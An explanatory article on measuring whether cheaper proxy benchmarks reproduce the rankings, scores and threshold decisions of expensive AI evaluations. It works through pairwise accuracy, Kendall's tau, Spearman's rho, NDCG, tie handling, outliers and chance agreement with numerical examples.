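# Measuring whether a cheaper proxy benchmark preserves the conclusions of an expensive reference evaluation

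## What does it mean for a cheap benchmark to stand in for an expensive one?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, used to measure and compare AI models. Developers use benchmarks to find out whether a change to a model helped, companies to choose between products, and laboratories to judge whether a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Some benchmarks now cost thousands of dollars per model to run, so people often run something smaller or simpler and treat the result as if the expensive benchmark had produced it. Researchers can test whether that substitution is safe.

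The *reference evaluation*, or reference, is the expensive benchmark whose conclusions someone wants to reproduce. The *proxy benchmark*, or proxy, is the cheaper evaluation that replaces it. An *item* is one question or task in either. *Fidelity* is the degree to which the proxy leads to the same conclusions as the reference.

### Scores and their price

On most benchmarks a model's score is an average over items. The model earns a mark on each item, often simply 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the score is the mean of the marks. With $N$ items, and $s_{m,i}$ for the mark of model $m$ on item $i$, the reference score is

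$$r_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{m,i}.$$

A model that solves 380 of 500 items on the reference benchmark has a score of $r_m = 0.76$. Its score on the proxy is $\hat{r}_m$, where the hat marks it as a stand-in for $r_m$. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, take the same average over errors instead of successes and treat it as an estimate of how the model would do on new items from the same source. The estimate is sound if the items are independent of the model (nobody trained on them), are a random sample from one population, and are numerous enough. This view also explains why a cheap stand-in could work, since if 500 items are a sample, 100 of them are also a sample, though a noisier one.

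The expense comes mostly from items that require a model to act as an agent. On an older benchmark, an item is one question and one answer. On an agentic benchmark, the model reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and tries again. Each step needs at least one call to the model, and a task can take dozens of steps. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $0.006 per item on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They estimated roughly 200 times as much, $1.19 per item, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that the model must resolve by editing code.

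The totals were higher for the stronger models of mid-2026. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) took the measured costs of three of them from a public leaderboard in June 2026. One pass over SWE-bench Verified cost $715 with Claude 5, $760 with GPT-5.5 and $935 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On SWE-bench Multimodal, which has 517 tasks, a pass cost between $641 and $2,270. One pass is rarely enough, because a team that is tuning an agent measures again after each change. Thirty passes over SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.5 would cost $22,800.

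The cost of an evaluation depends heavily on the model. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific agents working on Earth systems and natural hazards, lists evaluation costs from $43 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to $3,272 for Claude Fable 5. Question-and-answer benchmarks are no longer always cheap either. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that evaluates models independently, spent about $2,200 running Claude Fable 5 on the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the highest cost it had recorded for any model on that test.

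Time can be as much of an obstacle as money. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed laboratory, has 134 tasks, and each trial lasts at least 12 hours. Running three trials per task therefore takes at least 4,824 hours of agent time for one model. The trials can run in parallel, but that requires more machines.

Repeating runs and giving each attempt more computing power raise costs further. An agent's performance varies from one run to the next, so a careful evaluator repeats the run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one pass of nine models over the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, at about $40,000, and eight passes at about $320,000. Evaluators also have no natural point at which to cut an agent off. In March 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results suggesting that evaluations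 with modest limits on computing power understate what models can do on cybersecurity tasks. An evaluator who takes this seriously will allow more computing power for each attempt.

### Three kinds of proxy

The simplest proxy is a subset of the reference's own items. *SWE-bench Verified Mini* keeps 50 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Every item still tests what the reference tests, because it comes from the reference. The smaller set gives less precise results, and it may be unbalanced if the selection favours some kinds of item over others. The saving is limited because each remaining item costs as much as before. The Mini benchmark's results page lists one run with the model o3 that cost $585.71 and solved none of the 50 issues.

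A proxy can also be a prediction from other, cheaper benchmarks. In PACE, for example, Song and colleagues fit a formula that estimates a model's score on SWE-bench Verified or another agentic benchmark from its results on at most a few hundred short questions. Here $\hat{r}_m$ is the formula's output rather than a plain average. The questions need not resemble the reference's tasks. The method works as long as models that do well on certain cheap items also tend to do well on the expensive ones.

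The remaining option is to write new tasks. In the *EVALBUILDER* framework (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents write about 50 original tasks and a program to score them, aiming to rank models as the reference does. New tasks can be short, easy to grade and free of the reference's heavy infrastructure. But their only link to the reference is the writer's success in making the results agree, so this kind of proxy needs the most evidence that it can stand in for the reference.

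(Shi and colleagues save money in yet another way. They keep every item and stop each run once a classifier is confident about how it will end. The scores that come out are partly predictions, so much the same doubts apply to them.)

Proxy builders usually need some models' results on the reference to pick informative items, fit the formula, or revise new tasks until the rankings match. These models are the *source models*; Zhu and colleagues call them visible models, and Song and colleagues call them calibration models. *Held-out models* are those whose results played no part in building the proxy. The distinction matters because a proxy is meant to evaluate models that nobody has yet run on the reference.

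### What people conclude from a reference

It is tempting to ask simply whether a proxy "agrees" with its reference. But people draw at least five different conclusions from an evaluation:

- Which of two models is better. A developer who has changed a model wants to know whether the new version beats the old one.
- Which model is best. This is what the top line of a leaderboard is for.
- By how much one model beats another. A buyer weighs this against price. In one comparison by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on its index of model ability, at $3.26 and $7.63 per task. If a proxy turned that tie into a five-point lead for the dearer model, the buyer might pay more than double for nothing.
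- What score a model gets. Anyone who publishes a number, or tracks progress over years, needs the value itself.
- Whether a model passes a threshold, such as a minimum for release or a level of ability that calls for extra safeguards.

A proxy can preserve one of these and lose another. The table gives invented scores for four models on a reference and three proxies. Suppose the threshold is 0.70, so models A and B pass on the reference and C and D fail.

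| Model | Reference $r_m$ | Compressed proxy | Shifted proxy | Close proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The compressed proxy puts all six pairs of models in the right order, so it also identifies the best model. That is enough for a developer who only wants to know which version is better. But it shrinks the gap between A and D from 0.40 to 0.12, which makes it useless for judging distances, and no model reaches the threshold. The shifted proxy preserves every gap, but every score is 15 points too low, and again no model reaches the threshold. The close proxy has no score off by more than 4 points and puts all four models on the correct side of the threshold, but it ranks the wrong model first.

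If a proxy reproduced every score exactly, the other four conclusions would follow. Correct gaps imply a correct order, and a correct order implies the correct winner. None of these implications holds in reverse, as the compressed and shifted proxies show. The close proxy shows that scores that are only approximately right don't guarantee even the correct order. If each score may be off by 4 points, any two models less than 8 points apart on the reference can change places. Models A and B, for example, are 6 points apart. Since the models that people most want to compare often have similar scores, a small average error is weaker evidence of a correct order than it may seem.

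Whether a proxy is good enough for a pass-or-fail decision depends on how close the models' scores are to the threshold, as well as on the proxy itself. If the threshold is 0.70, an error of 4 points doesn't change the result for a model at 0.90, but it can for a model at 0.71.

Something like the shifted proxy occurred in practice with ImageNet, an image classification benchmark that shaped the field in the 2010s. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how researchers rebuilt it with new images, following the original collection method as closely as they could, and ran established models on the result. The models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed intact. The new set would therefore have ranked those models correctly but underestimated their accuracy on the original.

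Even without a proxy, which model ranks first can depend on which other models are in the comparison. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, studied HELM, a broad benchmark from Stanford, and found that a fraction of its items was enough to rank models correctly. They also found that removing a low-ranked model could change the leader. This can happen because HELM ranks models by how often each one beats the others. It cannot happen when models are ranked by a plain average over items, since each model's score is then independent of the others.

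Researchers working on proxies increasingly separate these conclusions. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) sets two objectives, "score fidelity" for how closely the pass rates match and "ranking fidelity" for whether the order is preserved. Developers, according to the paper, use rankings to compare candidate changes and investigate regressions. Song and colleagues fit one formula to predict a model's score and another to predict which of two models is stronger. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests whether predicted scores support the same decisions as real ones, counting only pairs of models whose true scores differ by a minimum margin, such as two or five points.

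A claim of fidelity should therefore specify the reference, the conclusion and the conditions, so that others can check it. An example is "This proxy orders two models as SWE-bench Verified does, provided that their scores on SWE-bench Verified differ by at least five points." The claim "This proxy is faithful to SWE-bench Verified" is too vague because it omits the conclusion and the conditions.

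### Fidelity and validity

Tests of fidelity compare a proxy with its reference and assume the reference is correct, so they cannot show whether the reference itself measures the right thing. That is a question of *validity*, which Freiesleben and Zezulka locate in the inference that somebody draws from a score and in the assumptions behind that inference. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified but advised against it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited the items that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, which is about one item in six across the whole benchmark. OpenAI also warned that models may have seen problems and solutions in training. A proxy with perfect fidelity to SWE-bench Verified would reproduce all of these faults. References for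 the same skill can also disagree with each other. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares GSO and SWE-fficiency, which both test whether agents can make software run faster, on the eight submissions that appear in both. The official rankings disagree on 9 of the 28 pairs, so a proxy that matched one ranking perfectly would be wrong on nine pairs by the other.

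### What there is to check

A proxy can fail in several ways, and each needs its own check. It may rank models differently from the reference, or agree with it only by chance. A proxy that somebody has adjusted until it ranks the source models correctly may have captured peculiarities of those models, and only held-out models can reveal this. Models' answers also vary from run to run, so a builder who chose items or scoring rules to suit one batch of answers may have fitted the noise in it. Evaluators can check for this with *fresh responses*, which are answers they collect again from the models after the proxy is final.

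Two checks concern the scores behind the ranking. *Calibration* is how close $\hat{r}_m$ comes to $r_m$ and whether the proxy shrinks or stretches the gaps between models. *Discrimination* is the proxy's ability to separate two models by more than its own noise. A single run on 50 pass-or-fail items can only produce scores in steps of 0.02, whereas 500 items allow steps of 0.002. Two models that differ by 0.01 on the reference will therefore either tie on the 50-item benchmark or differ by at least 0.02.

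## How is agreement between two rankings of models measured?

The most direct way to compare two rankings is to take the models two at a time and check whether the proxy and the reference rank the same one higher. With $K$ models there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so 5 models give 10 comparisons and 20 models give 190.

### Pairwise accuracy, tau and rho

A pair is *concordant* if both benchmarks favour the same model and *discordant* if they favour different ones. Let $C$ and $D$ be the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. If no two models have the same score, every pair is one or the other, and *pairwise accuracy* is the concordant share:

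$$\text{PAcc} = \frac{C}{C+D}.$$

*Kendall's tau* uses the same two counts but takes their difference:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

It runs from -1, when the proxy reverses every pair, to 1, when it reverses none. Since the concordant and discordant shares add up to 1, $\tau = 2\,\text{PAcc} - 1$, or equivalently

$$\text{PAcc} = \frac{1+\tau}{2}.$$

When there are no ties, tau and pairwise accuracy contain the same information on different scales. A tau of 0.8 means the proxy reverses one pair in ten, and a tau of 0.5 means it reverses one in four. A proxy that ordered models at random would average a tau of 0 and a pairwise accuracy of 0.5, so an accuracy of 0.6 is only 0.1 above chance.

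*Benchmark^2* (2026) averages the tau between a benchmark and each of the others in its field, and calls a result above 0.7 high consistency and one between 0.4 and 0.7 moderate. Two rankings with a tau of 0.7 disagree on 15% of model pairs, and two with a tau of 0.4 disagree on 30%. These thresholds may suit benchmarks that different people built to test related skills, but they are low for a proxy meant to replace its reference.

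*Spearman's rho* compares positions instead of pairs. If $d_m$ is the difference between model $m$'s rank on the proxy and its rank on the reference, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{K(K^2-1)}.$$

This is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation coefficient, computed on ranks instead of scores. The table works through an example with five models.

| Model | Reference score | Proxy score | Reference rank | Proxy rank | $d_m^2$ |
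|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0.61 | 0.74 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.62 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 0.35 | 0.55 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The proxy reverses B and C and gets the other nine pairs right. Pairwise accuracy is therefore 9/10 = 0.9, and tau is (9 - 1)/10 = 0.8. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so rho is 1 - 12/120 = 0.9. (It is a coincidence that rho equals pairwise accuracy here.)

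Rho is more sensitive than tau to a single model placed far out of order, because it squares each model's displacement in rank. Suppose the reference order is A, B, C, D, E. One proxy gives B, C, D, E, A, and another gives C, B, A, E, D. Both reverse four pairs, so tau is 0.2 for each. But rho is 0 for the first, which moves the best model to last place, and 0.5 for the second, which makes only smaller moves. For a developer comparing two versions of a model, pairwise accuracy is easier to interpret than rho.

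In larger groups of models, rho is usually higher than tau, so it can make a proxy look better. If the scores of many models on two benchmarks follow a joint normal distribution, a rho of 0.95 corresponds to a tau of about 0.81, so nearly one pair in ten is still reversed. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) chose five of 112 time-series classification datasets and obtained a rho of 0.95 with the full ranking. They also report several other measures, including the average number of places a model moves, which is 0.4 in the five-model example.

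Some papers base their claim to preserve rankings on looser measures than any of these. In *SimBA*, Subramani, Gomez and Diab (2025) found that one of HELM's 16 datasets was enough for 95% "coverage", by which they mean the Pearson correlation between win rates on the subset and win rates on the full benchmark. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line, so it can be high even when neighbouring models swap ranks. Under the same normal assumption, a coefficient of 0.95 again means that about one pair of models in ten is reversed.

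Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, count a model's rank as preserved if it shifts by no more than 5%. By this standard, they preserved the rank of every model on HellaSwag, a 10,000-item test of commonsense reasoning, using 1/25 of the items. In a list of 100 models, a 5% shift is five places, so two models nine places apart can swap order if the higher one falls five places and the lower one rises five. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) instead requires the whole ranking to match exactly, and the five-model proxy would fail this test because of one close pair.

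### Ties and near-ties

Small proxy benchmarks produce more ties than large ones. Suppose two models each solve 70% of the items in the long run, and their successes are independent. On 50 pass-or-fail items they will get the same score about 9% of the time, compared with about 3% on 500 items. Anyone measuring agreement between the rankings has to decide how to count these ties.

Let $T_p$ be the number of pairs that tie on the proxy but not on the reference. Suppose models B and C in the five-model example had both scored 0.72 on the proxy, so that $C = 9$, $D = 0$ and $T_p = 1$. Three common rules for handling this tie would give three different accuracies.

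| Treatment of a proxy tie | Formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as an error | $C/(C+D+T_p)$ | 0.90 |
| Earns half credit | $(C+T_p/2)/(C+D+T_p)$ | 0.95 |
| Left out | $C/(C+D)$ | 1.00 |

Zhu and colleagues count proxy ties as errors and leave out pairs that tie on the reference, since those pairs have no order to reproduce. In one of their results, Claude Opus 4.7 built a proxy for SWE-bench Verified that gave all three held-out models the same score, so it scored 0 out of 3 on the pairs among them. A proxy that ranked the three models in exactly the wrong order would also have scored 0, although a tie is merely uninformative. With half credit for ties, the rule in *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), the proxy would have scored 1.5 out of 3, the expected score from guessing.

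Researchers in machine translation have argued about ties for longer than the builders of AI benchmarks. Their reference is human judgement of translations, which is slow and expensive, and their proxies are automatic *metrics*, programs that score a translation in seconds. The annual Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT, has tested metrics against human judgement since 2007. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, show that WMT used several versions of tau over the years, which differ mostly in their treatment of ties. The version of 2010 to 2012, which returned from 2017 to 2020, was

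$$\tau_{10} = \frac{C-D-T_p}{C+D+T_p}.$$

Doubling Zhu and colleagues' pairwise accuracy and subtracting 1 gives $\tau_{10}$, so Deutsch and colleagues' criticism of $\tau_{10}$ also applies to the newer measure. A tie can only lower the result, so a metric's developer can gain by breaking ties at random, since about half of them will come out right. Deutsch and colleagues estimate that this would raise $\tau_{10}$ for MaTESe, a metric with many ties, from -0.459 to about 0.15. A proxy builder could do the same by adding a tiny random number to every score. Giving ties half credit removes the incentive, because random tie-breaking would give the same credit on average.

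Leaving ties out creates the reverse incentive, to turn difficult pairs into ties so that they disappear. Many statistics packages offer a compromise, *tau-b*:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_r)(C+D+T_p)}},$$

where $T_r$ counts the pairs that tie only on the reference. For the tied version of the five-model example it gives 0.95. But tau-b has no value when every model has the same score, because the denominator is then zero. WMT computed tau-b separately for each source sentence, averaged the results, and dropped the sentences where it had no value. Deutsch and colleagues exploited this by rounding one metric's scores to a few levels. Many difficult sentences then became all ties and dropped out, and the average rose by a large margin. The same could happen to anyone who averages tau-b over the categories of an AI benchmark, so the number of categories that went into the average should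 accompany it.

Ties on the reference raise a different problem, because they may be real. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six translations whose human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric reproduces the four-way tie but reverses the last two translations, so it is wrong about one pair of 15. Another gives six different scores in ascending order. It is wrong about six pairs, since it separates translations that people judged equal. Tau-b rates the two metrics almost the same, at 0.78 and 0.77, and the version of tau that leaves out all ties prefers the metric with six errors. Deutsch and colleagues propose an accuracy that also gives credit for correct ties:

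$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C+T_{rp}}{C+D+T_r+T_p+T_{rp}},$$

where $T_{rp}$ counts the pairs that tie on both sides. It rates the metrics at 0.93 and 0.60.

Exact ties are much rarer between whole systems than between single translations, because a system's score is an average over many items. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) ignores them for this reason. Near-ties are more common, and a near-tie on the reference may be just noise. An evaluator can set a margin and treat any smaller difference as a tie. Deutsch and colleagues search for the margin that gives each metric its best result, so that metrics with finely graded scores can also get credit for ties. The best margin did not always carry over to new data. For Chinese to English, the 2021 margin fitted the 2022 data poorly, probably because human scores tied in 23% of pairs in one year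 and 41% in the other. Choosing the margin after seeing the results gives a proxy builder another way to make the proxy look better, so it is safer to fix the margin beforehand.

Another response is to drop near-equal pairs. Deutsch and colleagues note that WMT's organisers at one point kept only pairs with a large difference in human score, to make sure that the order of each pair was reliable. In the original five-model example, B and C are only 0.03 apart on the reference. If pairs closer than 0.05 don't count, the proxy's only error disappears and its accuracy rises from 0.9 to 1. Someone who cares mainly about close competitors might do the opposite and keep only pairs less than 0.12 apart. Four pairs remain (A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D), and accuracy falls to 0.75. All three figures are correct, but each covers a different set of pairs, so a reader needs to know the rule to interpret them.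 Agreement generally depends on the gap between two models, and *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) uses this pattern to measure how small a gap a proxy can detect.

### Giving more weight to the top

Tau penalizes swapping the two worst models as much as swapping the two best, but most people who consult a leaderboard care more about the best models. The simplest alternative is *top-k recovery*, the share of the reference's $k$ best models that are also among the proxy's $k$ best. It ignores order within the top $k$. With $k = 1$, it only records whether the proxy and the reference rank the same model first.

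*Normalized discounted cumulative gain*, or NDCG, comes from research on search engines and does take that order into account. Each model has a relevance, $rel$, which is higher for better models. One goes down the proxy's ranking to place $k$ and adds up the relevances, dividing each by a number that grows with the place $p$:

$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{p=1}^{k} \frac{rel_p}{\log_2(p+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{DCG@}k \text{ of the reference order}}.$$

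The model in first place gets full weight, the second 63% and the third 50%. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) uses both measures to judge how well a method identifies good prediction algorithms. It sets each candidate's relevance to its distance from the worst candidate, whose own relevance is 0. For the five models, the relevances are then 0.37, 0.29, 0.26, 0.15 and 0. The table compares four proxies, each of which swaps one pair of models with adjacent ranks. Tau is 0.8 and rho is 0.9 in every row.

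| Reversed pair | Finds the best model | Top-3 recovery | NDCG@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | No | 1 | 0.957 |
| B and C | Yes | 1 | 0.994 |
| C and D | Yes | 0.67 | 0.919 |
| D and E | Yes | 1 | 1 |

NDCG@3 falls furthest for the proxy that swaps C and D, although only the proxy that swaps A and B picks the wrong winner. Swapping C and D replaces C in the top three with the much weaker D, whereas A and B are fairly close and both stay in the top three. NDCG therefore depends more on selecting good models at the top than on finding the winner, and anyone who needs the winner should check for it separately.

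NDCG also tends to look high, because a useless proxy still scores well above zero. With these five models, a random order would average an NDCG@3 of 0.67, and the fully reversed order would get 0.33. An NDCG of 0.9 is therefore much weaker evidence of agreement than a tau of 0.9.

When the top of the ranking matters most, an evaluation can also devote more computation to stronger models. Perlitz and colleagues designed Flash-HELM, a less computationally intensive version of HELM, to do this. It first runs a new model on 20 examples per scenario (HELM's name for a task area) and stops if the model clearly belongs near the bottom. Stronger models go on to 50, 200, 1,000 or all examples. On seven models not used in its design, Flash-HELM used up to 200 times less computation than HELM and produced similar ranks. Because it deliberately ranks weaker models less precisely, an ordinary tau would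 penalise it for errors that its designers had decided to accept.

### The choice of models

The same proxy can have very different correlations with the reference depending on which models are compared. The next table shows the five-model example with fewer models and with a very weak model, F, added. F scores 0.05 on the reference and 0.20 on the proxy.

| Models compared | Pairs | Pairwise accuracy | Tau | Rho |
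|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| A to E | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| A to F | 15 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The proxy makes one mistake in every row, and it is always the same mistake. The weaker models only add pairs that are easy to get right. In general, if a proxy has a tau of $\tau$ on $K$ models, adding one that both benchmarks put last changes it to

$$\tau' = \frac{(K-1)\tau + 2}{K+1},$$

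which is higher than $\tau$ unless $\tau$ was already 1.

A wide range of ability among the models has the same effect, even without an outlier. Suppose a proxy's score equals the reference score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the reference scores and errors are both normally distributed. If the models' reference scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the expected tau is about 0.80. If the models are all close competitors, with a standard deviation of 0.03, it is about 0.34. A builder who tests the proxy on everything from small open models to the current leaders will therefore report a tau near 0.80, but a developer who uses it to choose between two good candidates will get agreement nearer 0.34.

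*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects to the standard practice of computing tau over all pairs of summarization systems, because this includes pairs with an obvious difference in quality and so rewards metrics for easy decisions. The paper proposes a correlation based on the kind of pairs that people need to compare. *Balance of Benchmarks* does something similar for AI models, using 209 comparisons between models that are at most three places apart in the upper half of a ranking.

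A narrow group of models can also produce a high correlation if differences in general ability largely determine how its members rank on every test. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* looked for the benchmark that best predicted each of 132 others, and the median correlation was 0.97. Some of the pairs were odd, such as GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests collecting information from the web. Their correlation was 0.99. The paper attributes this to the fact that only leading models had scores on both, and whichever was strongest overall tended to do best on either test. It calls such correlations inflated and says they don't reflect a meaningful relationship between the benchmarks. A proxy could likewise agree closely with its reference without testing the same skill, and could fail as soon as someone trains a model that is strong in one area and weak in another.

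The best-known study of outliers comes from machine translation. WMT's organisers originally used Spearman's rho, but replaced it with Pearson's coefficient in 2014 because rho harshly penalised metrics for reordering systems with very similar scores. Pearson's coefficient is more sensitive to extreme scores. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) recomputed WMT's 2019 results without the systems that people had rated far above or below the rest. Across 22 English-to-German systems, the metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings. Without two outliers, the correlation was -0.01, which means that YiSi-2 could be used to identify terrible systems but not to rank the other 20.

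Outliers also hid differences between metrics. BLEU, the traditional metric, counts word sequences shared with a human translation. On the same 22 systems, it had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.99 for ESIM, a neural metric. Without the outliers, the correlations were 0.81 for BLEU and 0.93 for ESIM.

These are Pearson coefficients. Rank correlations are harder to inflate in this way because they ignore how far the last-placed model trails the others. If a proxy ordered 20 models no better than chance but correctly placed two much weaker models at the bottom, its expected tau across all 22 would be about 0.18. It is therefore worth checking for outliers when a proxy has a high Pearson coefficient but a low tau.

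Mathur and colleagues recommend a test for outliers that uses only the reference scores. It measures each score's distance from the median, in units of the *median absolute deviation*, or MAD:

$$z_m = \frac{r_m - \text{median}(r)}{\text{MAD}}, \qquad \text{MAD} = 1.483 \times \text{median}\,|r_m - \text{median}(r)|.$$

Models with a $z_m$ above 2.5 or below -2.5 are outliers. For models A to F, the median is 0.555 and the MAD is 0.185, so F has a $z_m$ of -2.7 and is an outlier. The more familiar method, which uses the mean and standard deviation, would give F a score of only about -1.9 and keep it. The score is closer to zero because F itself lowers the mean and increases the standard deviation.

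Removing outliers is not always fair, because a proxy's scores for them can also be wrong. For Gujarati-to-English translation, most metrics scored one poor system too highly, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. The higher figure hides an error that a user would want to know about. Reporting agreement both with and without outliers avoids having to choose. Mathur and colleagues also advise plotting the two sets of scores against each other, since very different patterns of error can produce the same coefficient.

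Restricting the comparison to a handful of the best models doesn't solve the problem either, because so few models can't give a reliable measure of agreement. When Mathur and colleagues computed correlations for groups of four German-to-English systems, BLEU agreed perfectly with human ratings on the systems ranked 2 to 5, but its correlation was -1 on those ranked 1 to 4, even though the two groups share three systems. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) follows published advice to use at least ten models with a range of performance levels, and compares fifteen, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol. Using at least ten models is sound advice, but a wide performance range also inflates correlations. Reporting a separate figure for pairs of models with similar performance would address this while keeping the broad set.

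### Perlitz and colleagues on HELM

Perlitz and colleagues proposed a measure, *Decision Impact on Reliability* (DIoR), of how much a reference benchmark's conclusions depend on design choices that could reasonably have been different, such as which datasets to include and how many items to take from each. To compute it for HELM's choice of 16 scenarios, they drew 16 at random from the same list, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again. They compared the new ranking with the original by Kendall's tau and repeated this 1,000 times. DIoR is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval of the results, so it describes a bad draw instead of an average one. For conclusions other than the ranking, they replaced tau with a suitable measure, such as the probability that the top two models change places.

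HELM's ranking depended heavily on the choice of scenarios and very little on the choice of items. Perlitz and colleagues concluded that the way to reduce a benchmark's computation is to cut items and keep all the datasets. Adjacent models often changed places even with every item included, but for models two places apart, a quarter of the computation kept the average error rate below 5%.

This seems to contradict Subramani and colleagues, who found that one HELM dataset could represent nearly the whole benchmark. The different measures probably explain much of the disagreement. Pearson correlation can be 0.95 even when many neighbouring models swap ranks. Subramani and colleagues also picked the dataset that best represented the others, whereas DIoR uses random choices and reports a result close to the worst among them.

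Perlitz and colleagues also give an example of how adding low-ranked models can change the leader under HELM's *mean win rate*, the average share of the other models that a model beats. Model A scores 10 on each of three tests, and model B scores 12, 12 and 8. When only these two are compared, B leads because it wins two of the three tests. Adding model C, which scores 9 on every test, ties A and B at 0.67, because A beats C on all three tests while B loses to C on the third. Adding a fourth model that scores slightly below 9 on every test puts A ahead by 0.78 to 0.67, although B still has the higher average score.

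On HELM, the top two models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the smaller Cohere Medium was included. Perlitz and colleagues expect this to be common, because companies often release a model in several sizes, and the largest version beats the smaller ones on almost every test, which raises its win rate. When a reference ranks models by win rate, adding a weak model to the leaderboard can therefore change a proxy's tau even if no score on either benchmark changes. Both rankings need to use the same list of models, and the list should be reported with the result.

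## How much of the measured agreement could be chance or noise?

Even a proxy unrelated to its reference will put some pairs of models in the right order. With only a handful of models, it may order most pairs correctly by chance, so a reported accuracy means little without knowing how high an accuracy chance alone could produce. The reference scores are also noisy, because they come from a limited number of items and from agents whose performance varies between runs.

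### Chance agreement among few models

If a proxy ranks $K$ models at random, so that every order is equally likely, the variance of tau is

$$\text{Var}(\tau) = \frac{2(2K+5)}{9K(K-1)}.$$

Pairwise accuracy is $(1+\tau)/2$, so its standard deviation is half that of tau. For random rankings of ten models, the variance of tau is 50/810, or 0.062, so the standard deviation is 0.25 for tau and 0.12 for pairwise accuracy. About 95% of random rankings have a pairwise accuracy within 1.96 standard deviations of 0.5, or between 0.26 and 0.74. Ordering 70% of the pairs among ten models correctly is therefore not enough evidence that a proxy is better than a random ranking.

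Ten models form 45 pairs. The share of heads in 45 independent coin tosses has a standard deviation of only 0.075, but the share of pairs that agree by chance varies more because the pairs depend on each other. A ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, and a single misplaced model can put as many as nine pairs in the wrong order. The standard deviation for the 45 pairs is the same as for about 16 independent coin tosses, and for the 4,950 pairs among 100 models it is the same as for about 217.

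| Models | Pairs | Standard deviation of a random proxy's accuracy | Middle 95% of random proxies | Approximate 95% interval around an observed 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 0.16 | 0.19–0.81 | 0.56–0.96 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.12 | 0.26–0.74 | 0.66–0.94 |
| 14 | 91 | 0.10 | 0.30–0.70 | 0.71–0.93 |
| 30 | 435 | 0.064 | 0.37–0.63 | 0.77–0.90 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.034 | 0.43–0.57 | 0.81–0.88 |

Three models can be ranked in six ways, so a random proxy gets all three pairs right one time in six. Zhu and colleagues' test used three held-out models, so even a perfect result on it can't rule out chance. With five models, a random proxy gets a perfect result one time in 120.

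High agreement is also more likely to arise by chance when a builder tries many proxies and reports the best. A worthless proxy's agreement exceeds 0.74 on ten models about 2.5% of the time. If a builder tries 20 worthless proxies whose rankings are unrelated to each other, the probability that at least one exceeds 0.74 is about 40%.

Beating chance is a low bar, though. Song and colleagues tested PACE on 14 models and report a pairwise accuracy of around 85%, averaged over four agentic benchmarks. For a single test of 14 models, that would be 3.5 standard deviations above 0.5, so luck is not a plausible explanation. It is much less clear whether the true figure is closer to 75% or 90%. The last column of the table shows this uncertainty. It uses a standard approximation for Kendall's tau, which Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics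 Using Resampling Methods*, give along with its limits:

$$\tanh\!\left(\text{arctanh}(\tau) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.437}{K-4}}\right).$$

A pairwise accuracy of 0.85 corresponds to a tau of 0.70. With 14 models, the interval for tau runs from 0.43 to 0.86, or 0.71 to 0.93 in pairwise accuracy.

### Intervals from resampling

This formula assumes normally distributed scores, but the *bootstrap* does not. One draws $K$ models at random from the $K$ tested, allowing repeats, recomputes the accuracy, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

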